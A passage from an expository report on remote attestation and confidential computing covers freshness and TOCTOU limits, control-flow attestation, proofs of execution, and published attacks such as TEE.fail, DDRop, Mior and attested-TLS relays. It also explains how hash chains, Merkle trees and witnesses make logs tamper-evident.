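5. Nobody can reset the registers without restarting the machine.
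6. The nonce was unpredictable, and the verifier really compared it with the one in the quote.
7. The TPM that answered belongs to the machine in question, and nobody passed the challenge to a different, honest machine.
8. The reference values are the right ones, and nobody has tampered with them.

For a confidential virtual machine, the processor's isolation and firmware replace the TPM in these premises. The dispatcher sees only the verifier's result, so it needs a ninth premise, that the verifier is honest and uncompromised. If each of the nine has a 0.5% chance of being false, the dispatcher's confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 95.5%. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) fairly describes hardware attestation as moving the question of trust "rather than dissolving it", since users depend on the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

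Even the sixth premise can fail. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a gap in the nonce handling of example code from Project Veraison, an open-source toolkit for building verifiers. A verifier with such a gap might accept an old quote even though the TPM worked correctly.

### The age of the facts

Suppose the truck's computer starts at 6:00 and measures its software. At 9:00 an attacker changes the logging program in memory. At 9:30 the dispatcher asks for attestation, and the TPM signs the new nonce together with the register values from 6:00. The quote passes even though its measurements are three and a half hours old.

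The RFC explains that a nonce dates the evidence only roughly. The nonce gives one date for the whole set of claims, not one for each, and the verifier can't tell how much time passed between when a claim was created and when it was collected. A machine might save values at boot and wait hours for a network connection before it receives a nonce. The RFC makes the signer responsible for ensuring that such values are still fresh when it signs them. This is a reasonable engineering rule, but a verifier can't confirm from the signature that the signer followed it.

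The RFC describes two alternatives to nonces. A machine with a trustworthy clock can timestamp each claim, which separates the time of measurement from the time of signing. The RFC warns that many TEEs have no clock inside their protection, but *TriHaRd* (2025) describes how TDX and SEV-SNP now protect a virtual machine's time counter from a malicious hypervisor. The counter only measures elapsed time, so the machine still has to get the date from another source. Alternatively, a central service can broadcast a new identifier at intervals, which every machine includes in its evidence until the next one arrives. This requires fewer messages but dates the evidence only to within one interval.

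All three methods leave a race condition. The machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence, so the verifier can only decide how old the evidence can be before rejecting it. Requesting evidence more often shortens the period of uncertainty without eliminating it.

Specialists disagree about whether freshness is well understood. In *Security considerations of remote attestation (RFC9334)*, a 2024 discussion on the working group's mailing list, one participant wrote that everyone understands freshness and that managing keys deserves more attention. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, replied that freshness was his biggest worry. He asked whether a machine that receives a nonce takes new measurements or just returns stored values, and reported that an hour of discussion in another group had ended without a conclusion. In ordinary measured boot, the TPM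 returns stored values.

Some small devices measure their software again on request by computing a keyed hash over the challenge and all of their program memory. This detects any change that is still present, but malware can erase itself before the check. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an electricity meter that proves its software's integrity once per billing cycle. An attacker installs software that falsifies the consumption, then restores the original just before the check. The problem is called TOCTOU after the gap between the time of check and the time of use. An unpredictable schedule may not help, because malware can monitor the network and erase itself when it detects a request.

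The proposed remedy, RATA, adds a small hardware component that records when program memory last changed and includes that record in the same keyed hash. The verifier can then see when the last change happened, so malware that has erased itself still leaves a recent date behind. RATA also makes attestation faster. If nothing has changed since the last full check, the device can prove this in constant time without hashing its whole memory again. But RATA only detects changes made before the attestation, and it covers program memory, not the data the programs work on.

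### Bugs and inputs

Software that hasn't changed since it was measured may still misbehave. If a bug was already in the program when its publisher computed the reference value, the measurement will still match that value, as with the thermometer's conversion error.

An attacker can take over a correctly measured program without changing its code. Programs in languages such as C keep return addresses, which determine where execution continues after a subroutine, in the same writable memory as their data. If a program accepts an overlong input without checking its length, the input can overwrite a return address. In return-oriented programming, an attacker writes a series of these addresses to make short pieces of the program's own code run in an order the attacker chooses. The program file and its code in memory stay the same, so their hashes do too.

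A program with no bugs can also give wrong results if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the logging program reads a calibration offset from a settings file, and someone changes the offset from 0 to −4. The program will work as designed and record 9°C as "5". The verifier will detect the change only if the machine measures that file and somebody has supplied a reference value for it.

### Linux IMA

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, continues measured boot after startup. Before the system runs a program or opens another file covered by IMA's policy, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a list and extends a PCR. Nothing can remove an entry from the PCR, so a malicious program that ran for a minute and deleted itself still appears in the next quote.

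Remote attestation can also be fast. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested continuous attestation of servers with IMA and Keylime. Keylime detected a violation on a server in under one second, and after about three seconds the other servers had cut that server off by revoking its network key.

IMA measures only the files covered by a policy that the operator chooses. Reference values are also harder to keep current than for a boot sequence, because a running system opens far more files. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites a case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues, which found that operating system updates set off false alarms. Operators who see many false alarms may loosen the policy or stop paying attention. IMA examines files as they load, so *SoK: Runtime Integrity*, a survey by Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), classes it with the load-time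 defences, which do not prevent an attacker from corrupting a program's memory once it is running.

### Control-flow attestation

Control-flow attestation addresses attacks on running programs by recording the path that execution takes. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, divide a program into blocks of instructions that end in a branch, and give each block $N_i$ an identifier. A protected measurement engine then extends a running hash at every branch:

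$$H_i = H(H_{\text{prev}},\, N_i)$$

Control-flow attestation applies the PCR rule to steps of execution instead of whole programs. The verifier computes in advance the final values that legitimate paths produce. Return-oriented programming jumps between blocks that the program never connects, so it produces a final value that isn't among them.

Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow $2^{30}$ (about a billion) legitimate paths through a program, and a loop adds a new path for each possible number of repetitions. C-FLAT treats a loop as a separate small program and reports each distinct path through the loop, along with how many times execution followed it.

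Abera and colleagues tried this on the controller of a syringe pump, a device that dispenses small doses of fluid. The controller's program has about 13,000 instructions. Attestation added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed half a millilitre and 4.8 seconds when it dispensed two millilitres. At typical medical flow rates each dose takes an hour, so attestation lengthened it by between 0.03% and 0.13%. On a larger program that controls the temperature of a soldering iron, attestation added 237 microseconds to each control cycle.

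They also attacked the pump in three ways, and C-FLAT's output revealed all three. The first attack used return-oriented programming to dispense fluid that nobody had requested, and it produced an unknown hash. The second changed the variable that sets the dose. The path was legitimate, but the reported loop count showed how much fluid the pump had dispensed, which the verifier has to compare with the dose the doctor ordered. The third made the program register a key press that had never happened. This path was also legitimate, but Abera and colleagues note that the verifier can recognise the attack if it knows that nobody pressed the key. For the second and third attacks, the verifier has to get this knowledge from outside the device.

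C-FLAT does not cover attacks that change data without changing the program's execution path. If an attacker alters the truck's calibration offset in memory, the program still reads the probe, subtracts the offset and stores the result, so every hash matches the expected value. C-FLAT also assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the device.

Work since then has mostly focused on run time, hardware cost, and getting the evidence delivered. Recording adds more time when a program has more branches. In benchmark tests, *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) found the largest overheads in programs that branch constantly, such as a Python interpreter and a chess engine, and little overhead in numerical code with few branches. Dedicated hardware can speed up the recording, but *RunPBA* (2025) argues that custom chips are too costly and complex for wide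 adoption and instead uses security features already in some off-the-shelf microcontrollers. *HPCCFA* (2026) uses the performance counters that processors have for tuning software. It can show that a program left its expected path, but it doesn't prevent this.

According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), most recent designs send the whole list of branches instead of a single hash, because a verifier can't feasibly reconstruct a long path from its hash. A compromised device might not send the list. Attestation is still enough for a relying party that ignores any reading without valid evidence, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know what went wrong. Auditing designs therefore interrupt the program at set points, such as when storage is full, and transmit the list before the program can continue.

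### Proofs of execution

Attestation can show that a device holds the right program without showing that the program ran. Malware could leave a logging program untouched in memory, never call it, and make up the readings. A proof of execution links an output to a particular run of a particular program.

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, built such a system for very small processors, and published it in 2020 under the name APEX. The verifier sends a challenge, the device runs the program, and the device then computes a keyed hash over the challenge, the program, its output and a one-bit flag called EXEC. Only a hardware monitor can write this flag. The monitor sets it to 1 when the program starts at its first instruction, and resets it to 0 if any of the following happens:

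- Execution leaves the program before the last instruction, or enters it anywhere but at the first.
- An interrupt occurs, or another component accesses memory directly while the program runs.
- Anything modifies the program, the challenge or the finished output before the device has computed the hash.

The team used automated tools to prove that the hardware design follows these rules, and that a device following them produces unforgeable proofs as long as the keyed hash is secure. This holds even if malware controls all the other software on the device. The monitor adds about 2% to the registers and 12% to the logic of the attestation system it builds on, and it doesn't slow the program down. Computing the proof takes about 900 milliseconds for a full 8-kilobyte program memory on an 8 MHz processor. The team estimates that the lowest-overhead control-flow attestation hardware of the time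 would have roughly doubled the logic of the same processor.

APEX needs few resources, but its guarantee is narrower. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that APEX alone does not protect against control-flow attacks, so a crafted input can still exploit a bug in the proven program and take it over. *Tiny-CFA* adds control-flow attestation to address this. The ban on interrupts is also awkward for devices that must react quickly to events. Later designs extend the idea to larger computations, including neural networks in *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026).

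De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a fire sensor as a demonstration. Its proof rules out malware that makes up a temperature, because the program's instructions specify the input port it must read. They describe the sensor as one that "cannot lie" and write that a fire department receiving a reading with a valid proof can be sure the value deserves trust. But their threat model excludes physical attacks, and the port only carries the signal from a temperature sensor outside the processor. If someone packed ice around that sensor during a fire, the program would still run from its first instruction to its last, EXEC would stay at 1, and the fire department would receive a low temperature reading with a valid proof.

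## How can a validly signed attestation report be false?

An attestation report can be misleading about the machine even when its signature is valid. Someone may have copied the signing key out of the hardware and used it to sign reports for a computer with no protection. Genuine firmware may sign a measurement that an attacker has overwritten. Or the report may be accurate but describe a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection. Researchers found ways to do all three in 2025 and 2026.

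Some of the attacks take place on the wires between a server's processor and its memory. The processor keeps most of its working data on memory modules that plug into slots on the circuit board. Anyone who opens the case can reach the wires, so a trusted execution environment encrypts the data before sending them to the modules. An attacker gets access to the wires by fitting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

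### What memory encryption leaves out

The TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically. The stored bytes $C$ depend only on the key $K$, the memory address $a$ and the data $d$:

$$C = E_K(a, d)$$

If a program writes the same data $d$ to the same address $a$ twice, the same encrypted bytes $C$ appear twice. A stronger design would include a counter $v$ that increases with every write, so that $C = E_K(a, v, d)$.

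In a toy version, 62 stands for the combined effect of the key and the address. The deterministic rule adds 62 to the data and keeps the last two digits. The stronger rule also adds 13 for every write so far. Suppose the truck's logging program writes three readings to the same address.

| Write | Reading | Stored by the deterministic rule | Stored with the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 67 | 80 |
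| 2 | 9 | 71 | 97 |
| 3 | 5 | 67 | 6 |

Someone who watches the wires without knowing the 62 can still see that the third reading equals the first. If they learn the first reading some other way, they also know the third. The deterministic rule therefore reveals some of the information that encryption is supposed to hide.

It also doesn't provide freshness. Suppose an attacker stops the second write from reaching the memory module. The processor later reads back the old 67 and decrypts it to 5, although the program has just written a 9. The old value is genuine, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. Under the stronger rule, the processor would subtract 62 and 26 from the old 80 and get 92. A real design would also store a check value, which would reveal the mismatch.

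A server's memory would need far too many counters to keep on the processor. One tebibyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and an eight-byte counter for each would take up 128 gibibytes. The counters would have to go into the same exposed memory and would need protection themselves. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, calls deterministic encryption a step back from SGX, Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers. Intel made the change to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

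Processors partly compensate for this by restricting which software can access the encrypted bytes. According to a dissertation by Wilke, SGX and TDX stop software attackers from reading or writing them, while SEV-SNP stops only writing. AMD has since added an option called ciphertext hiding that blocks reading too. None of these restrictions applies to an interposer, because it connects directly to the wires.

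### Keys taken from genuine machines

TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, exploits this lack of secrecy. Earlier work had estimated that recording a server's memory traffic would cost about $170,000, but the team did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

On Intel servers, attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel-signed program, whose key certifies the keys that sign reports. The program ran in encrypted memory, but researchers recovered its key from repeated patterns in the encrypted bytes. They did this on machines with the status "UpToDate", which verifiers take to mean that a machine has all current security updates. With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report for code running on an ordinary computer.

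The team then did the same for AI workloads on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own attestation system. Once the processor's report was forged, nothing reliable tied the GPU's report to the machine presenting it. The team presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as its own, and ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook that passed the check without TEE protection.

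The consequences can reach beyond one server. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, keeps its contracts confidential with a master key that all its validating computers share. Chuang and colleagues extracted one computer's private key and used it to obtain the master key.

AMD's design limited the damage to attestation. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's platforms hold attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can access them. On AMD servers, Chuang and colleagues took a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, even with ciphertext hiding enabled. That is serious for the program's owner, but it doesn't by itself let anyone forge AMD's attestation reports.

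Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, preceded TEE.fail by a few weeks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both as specific to an older generation of its server processors with DDR4 memory. WireTap read memory traffic, while Battering RAM made two addresses point to the same memory location. TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that updates cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so a remedy has to wait for new hardware.

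An attacker can use a stolen attestation key far from the machine it came from. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes an attacker who has the attestation key of any one machine in the world and can redirect network traffic. This attacker can send a customer's connection to a compromised machine and present a report that passes verification. Suppose a verifier accepts reports from any of 10,000 genuine machines, and each independently has a 0.01% chance of being somewhere that lets an attacker extract its key. The chance that an attacker can extract at least one key is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%.

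### False measurements with genuine signatures

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that discards selected writes on their way to memory, so the processor reads stale data as if they were current. The attack works without extracting a key from the machine. The parts cost $159 per set, excluding labour, when the team bought enough for ten. Earlier interposers for DDR5 could only observe memory traffic and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. This one runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes.

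The attack on Intel TDX begins when the isolated software module that manages virtual machines sets up a new table of memory addresses. The interposer discards the blank entries that the module writes, so entries the attacker left there earlier stay in effect. These let the attacker's own virtual machine write to protected memory, including where the module stores that machine's launch measurement. The attacker replaces this measurement with that of a trusted machine. When the virtual machine requests a report, the module signs the false value as usual.

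The module is genuine and unmodified, and it computed the correct launch measurement at the start. The forgery works because memory no longer holds what the module last wrote there. Replacing the attestation keys would not help, because the attacker never had them. TDX's stronger, optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks tampering between virtual machines with different encryption keys. It doesn't prevent this forgery, because the attacker is tampering with a virtual machine that uses the attacker's own key.

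In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They copied its memory in readable form, then restored the original settings. The virtual machine kept running with an unchanged attestation status, so a customer who requested a new report afterwards would have found nothing wrong. DDRop can also interfere with virtual machines on AMD servers, but the team demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel servers.

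*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that forges AMD's attestation reports without an interposer. The attacker needs control of the server's hypervisor and its BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, along with a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The paper calls the attack software-only because nobody has to alter the hardware. When an SEV-SNP server starts, AMD's security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The team redirected those writes to the graphics card. The security processor appears to check the values by reading them back, and the card could return them correctly, so the start-up finished without errors. Part of the real table stayed uninitialised, and the hypervisor could rewrite the protections.

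The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. A related attack that used debug commands to read and change a protected machine's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers tested only one current processor. They think two older generations may be vulnerable but lacked the equipment to test them.

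Reading the values back would have caught a faulty memory chip, but it could not show that the replies came from memory. The security processor sends and receives signals over a wire, so it cannot distinguish memory from another device that gives the right replies. AMD can fix this particular flaw with new firmware. It dated its first fix August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the rest in December. But two earlier attacks, Fabricked and RMPocalypse, had also corrupted the table during start-up, and Mior worked despite the fix for Fabricked.

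### Genuine reports about the wrong machine

A report can also be false for a customer's purposes if it accurately describes a machine other than the one the customer meant to reach. Attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS connections, carries this risk. In ordinary TLS, the server's certificate shows whose server it is. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two attested versions that replace this certificate with attestation evidence. The client can then check what software the server runs, but not who operates the server, so an attacker can divert the connection to another server with acceptable evidence.

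Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied a different problem, the relay attack, in which an attacker passes a challenge to an honest machine and returns its answer. They began from a version of the protocol in which they had already fixed the diversion problem. Evidence sent during TLS's opening exchange, the handshake, has to include something that ties it to that particular connection. They tested seven candidates with ProVerif, a tool that analyses protocols mathematically:

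- the client's ordinary TLS nonce
- a separate nonce for attestation
- a value derived from the client's opening message
- the server's public key
- the attestation nonce with the value from the opening message
- the attestation nonce with the server's public key
- the attestation nonce with both of the other two.

All seven failed. The attack is simple when a nonce is the only safeguard. Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a protected server, and an attacker controls the machine that answers. The attacker forwards the hospital's nonce to a genuine protected server, gets back fresh, valid evidence, and passes it to the hospital. The hospital accepts the evidence and encrypts the records for the attacker's machine, because the nonce contains no information about who will receive them.

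Including the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. Sardar and colleagues point out that a bug may leak the private key, or that an operator may load it into the protected machine while it runs, which means a copy exists elsewhere. The flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, is an example. According to its public record, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, the evidence is tied to the temporary TLS key and not to the connection, so anyone who obtains the key can relay the session.

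Evidence sent during the TLS handshake can't contain a value that depends on the key that will protect the client's data, because TLS derives that key from a shared secret and a hash of the handshake messages, including the evidence itself. A server that attests after the handshake can include such a value. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the genuine server, with different keys, so the server's evidence will match only the attacker's connection to the server.

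Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, recommend moving to attestation after the handshake. An industry group archived its own vulnerable implementation in July 2026, and the software company Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. According to Sardar and colleagues, products from Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable that month. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's product as Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp data.

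Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, disputes how broadly some press coverage described the problem. Its *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* agrees that the flaw is real but argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Sakurai goes further and argues that a protocol that includes the server's certificate fails only if a private key leaks. Sakurai concludes that, bugs in the customer's software aside, such a leak would take a physical attack.

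Bugs are common enough that leaving them aside is a large omission. Sardar and colleagues add that keys can be predictable from the start. Some AMD processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, and software may use such numbers to generate its TLS keys. Sardar and colleagues don't claim that this broke any particular attested TLS product. Anjuna is right that the measurements and signatures worked as designed, so better hardware would not have protected the hospital, which needed a different protocol.

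### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their security promises do not cover such physical attacks. Intel's notice states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because the attacks are out of scope. Both companies had already excluded such attacks in their documentation.

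The researchers answer that customers buy these products to avoid trusting the operator, who has access to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", and that DDRop takes only one brief visit. A technician or contractor could make that visit, someone could plant the interposer in the supply chain, or a government could compel access. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain networks that let any machine join from anywhere if it presents a trusted attestation. The person with the strongest motive to cheat such a network may have the server at home.

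The exclusion is easier to defend for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because few people can enter the building and the provider has little to gain from attacking a customer. But the customer learns about the exclusion from the vendor's documents, not from the attestation report, which looks the same whether the server is in a guarded hall or a garage. Sardar and colleagues list WireTap and TEE.fail as having no CVE, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability, so a verifier that rejects machines with listed vulnerabilities would not reject a machine for being vulnerable to them.

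The vendors' reply does not cover Mior. The ETH Zurich team stayed within AMD's own threat model, which assumes that an attacker can modify the BIOS. AMD treated the attack as evidence of a flaw and issued firmware to address it.

### An organisation's word about where a machine stands

If the hardware can't resist someone who can open the case, a verifier can ask for evidence that only trustworthy people can open it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that attestation reports certify what code is running but not where. It adds a quote from a TPM to the TEE's report. The cloud provider issues the certificate for the TPM, so the quote shows that the machine belongs to the provider. The TPM and the TEE both record measurements of the virtual machine's startup, and the verifier compares the two sets to check that they come from the same physical machine. The paper proves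 in a formal model that this stops relays between machines, and describes a prototype built with Intel TDX on Google's cloud.

TEE Anchor is simpler. Every processor of the relevant kinds has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation signs a certificate listing the identifier of each machine it owns, and the verifier checks that the processor's identifier is in that certificate. In Sakurai's tests, this added about 5 milliseconds to verifying a TDX report. A TPM quote takes about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one, according to figures Sakurai cites from *Proof of Cloud*.

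The identifier also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. The manufacturer's certificate names the processor the key came from, so a verifier that accepts only the organisation's machines would reject a key extracted from a server in somebody's garage. In the earlier calculation, a verifier that accepts only 100 listed machines, each with the same 0.01% risk, would face a 1% chance of a stolen key instead of 63%. The risk should fall further if the organisation guards its machines better than the average owner.

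Intel and AMD have related schemes. Intel's lets owners sign for their machines, but it covers only Intel's TEEs. AMD's gives registered cloud providers their own signing key. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, instead keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Its members witness machines in person and vote on additions. This is slow and costly, but nobody has to rely on a single owner's word.

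These designs give the least protection against the machines' owner. TEE Anchor assumes that no attacker has physical access to the organisation's own machines, so it does not cover the dishonest technician or the compelled visit that De Meulemeester and colleagues considered. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the provider's self-interest, reasoning that a provider that attacked its own servers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for a large company, but the losses depend on someone discovering the attack, and DDRop left its victim's attestation status unchanged. Concern for reputation also does not protect customers from a court order that the provider must obey.

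They also don't cover every attack on a properly guarded machine. Mior doesn't require physical access to the server, so an intruder who took over the hypervisor and BIOS of a listed machine could forge its reports while the owner's certificate stayed valid. In a relay attack on attested TLS, the evidence comes from a genuine machine that may well be on the list, so its identifier would match. Sakurai's claim that TEE Anchor also counters these relays depends on the earlier argument that the TLS key could leak only through a physical attack.

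TEE Anchor's certificate records that an organisation once registered a processor and hasn't yet withdrawn the entry. It doesn't measure the machine's position, for example by timing its signals. If an employee carries the server out of the building, the certificate remains valid until somebody at the organisation revokes it. The verifier therefore needs another jurisdiction assumption, that the organisation is right about who can reach its machines. This assumption is narrower than trusting every administrator with a password, and it may be well founded for a large data centre. It would be much weaker for the computer in the vaccine truck. The fleet company could truthfully certify that it owns the computer, but other people may be able to reach it wherever the driver parks overnight.

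## What does a tamper-evident log prove about what happened?

Attestation describes a machine's state, but to judge a load of vaccine the dispatcher needs the readings from the whole trip. A log of those readings is tamper-evident if people who check it can detect that somebody has changed, removed or reordered entries. The usual designs need only a hash function and someone outside the truck to keep a short digest safe.

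### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for deciding what AI agents may do, uses a typical one. If $x_i$ is the content of entry number $i$, its hash is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, x_i).$$

This is the rule for extending a PCR, applied to events instead of programs. If someone changes the 10:14 reading, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Changing any entry therefore changes the last hash, called the head.

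Computing these hashes requires no secret, so anyone who controls the file can change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with a copy of its head stored elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that readers of any append-only log still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log inside its own systems.

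The newest entry is the easiest to alter undetected, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the final entry.

Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that one entry leads to a given head, the log's operator has to supply data for every later entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that such a proof might take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. The paper's tree-based design needed 3 kilobytes.

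### Merkle trees

To build a Merkle tree, the log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, just as it would change the head of a chain.

Suppose the truck's log has four entries whose hashes are 17, 42, 58 and 23, and a toy rule combines two hashes as $(3 \times \text{left} + \text{right}) \bmod 101$. The first pair gives 3 × 17 + 42 = 93. The second gives 3 × 58 + 23 = 197, which is 96 mod 101. Combining 93 and 96 gives 3 × 93 + 96 = 375, so the root is 375 mod 101 = 72.

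To check the third entry against the root it holds, the depot needs only the entry, its position and two other hashes, 23 and 93. It hashes the entry to get 58, combines 58 with 23 to get 96, and combines 93 with 96 to get 72, which matches the root. If someone had altered the entry so that it hashed to 60, the same steps would give 1 and then 78.

The two extra hashes are an inclusion proof. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of $2^{20}$ entries (about a million) contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A thermometer that takes one reading a minute would need about two years to fill such a log.

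An inclusion proof covers a single version of the log. The operator could sign one root today and another tomorrow that implies a different past. A consistency proof shows that the newer log extends the older one. When the truck's log had only two entries, its root was 93. To show that these entries haven't changed, the operator sends the depot the number 96, and the depot checks that 93 and 96 combine to give the new root, 72. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) states that the proof for a log of $n$ entries needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, which is 21 for a log of $2^{20}$ entries.

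Their standard also puts a 0 byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, an attacker could present a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry, and the root would still match.

These proofs protect a log only if people ask for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator is completely untrustworthy and that at least one auditor is honest. Whoever submits an event must immediately pass the resulting signed root to auditors, so that the submitter can't later help the operator erase the event. If the operator knows that nobody will check an entry, it can change that entry without being detected.

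### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, the standard by Laurie and colleagues, applies Merkle trees to website certificates. A certification authority might mistakenly or fraudulently give a stranger a certificate for a bank's website. Under the standard, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and the bank can search those logs for certificates it never requested. Sigstore's log does something similar for software signatures.

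When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which browsers can require before they accept the certificate. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and a log that can't provide one has failed to include the certificate as promised. As Laurie and colleagues explain, logging doesn't stop authorities from issuing bad certificates, but it allows others to find them. The bank can learn from the log that a certificate exists, but it must determine for itself that it didn't request one.

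### Attackers who seize the logging machine

Suppose an intruder takes over the truck's computer after it has logged 300 readings. If the computer protects the log with a single key, the intruder can rewrite all 300 and sign them again.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to protect the earlier entries. The truck's computer and a trusted machine at the depot start with the same secret key, $K_0$. The computer uses $K_0$ to make a keyed hash for the first entry, replaces the key with a hash of itself, and erases the old one. It repeats this after every entry:

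$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i).$$

The depot can compute every key from $K_0$. The intruder finds only $K_{300}$ and can't run the hash function backwards to recover $K_{299}$, so any change to the first 300 entries will fail the depot's check. The computer also encrypts the entries with changing keys, so the intruder can't read the old ones.

This property is called forward security, and it doesn't cover anything the computer writes after the break-in. The intruder can also truncate the log by deleting the last 20 genuine entries, so that it ends as it would if the computer had lost power. The depot can detect truncation if it knows how many readings to expect or requires a final entry that closes the log, but it can't recover the deleted readings or tell whether sabotage or a flat battery cut the log short.

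Sending digests off the machine more often leaves fewer entries that an intruder can alter. Agent Flight Recorder groups events into batches and writes a root hash for each batch to a public blockchain. With 100 events per batch and one event per second, an intruder can alter at most about 100 seconds of earlier history. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that writing the root hashes would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

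Forward security also assumes that the machine was honest until the intruder arrived. Crosby and Wallach think it is more realistic to distrust the operator from the start. A fleet company that planned to rewrite its logs could keep a copy of $K_0$.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest company can also keep two logs. Suppose it shows the depot a log full of 5°C readings to get the load accepted, and shows the maker of the cooling unit a log full of 9°C readings to claim on the warranty. This deception is known as a split view. Both logs are valid Merkle trees with valid proofs, and neither reader can detect the deception without comparing roots with the other. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of ten such forks, while comparison with the roots on the blockchain revealed all of them. Laurie and colleagues concede that Certificate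 Transparency has this weakness and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

Independent witnesses can make the comparison for everyone. Transparency.dev, a site for developers of these logs, describes how witnesses work. A log sends the witness a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of its current root. The witness asks for a proof that this checkpoint is consistent with the last one it signed for that log. It signs the new checkpoint only if the proof is valid. An honest witness that has signed the 5°C log will refuse to sign the 9°C log. Readers accept only checkpoints with enough witness signatures.

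The number of signatures a reader should require depends on the number other readers require. In a Hacker News discussion, agwa considered a design with ten witnesses in which ordinary users require three signatures. People who monitor the log must then require eight, because otherwise the operator could get three witnesses to sign one version of the log and the other seven to sign another. In general, if two readers require $p$ and $q$ signatures from $n$ witnesses, at least $p+q-n$ witnesses must have signed for both readers, and this number has to exceed the number of dishonest witnesses. If everyone requires six out of ten, the overlap is at least two, which is enough if one witness is dishonest. Monitors also have to check a checkpoint's age, because an operator can hide new entries by presenting an old checkpoint again.

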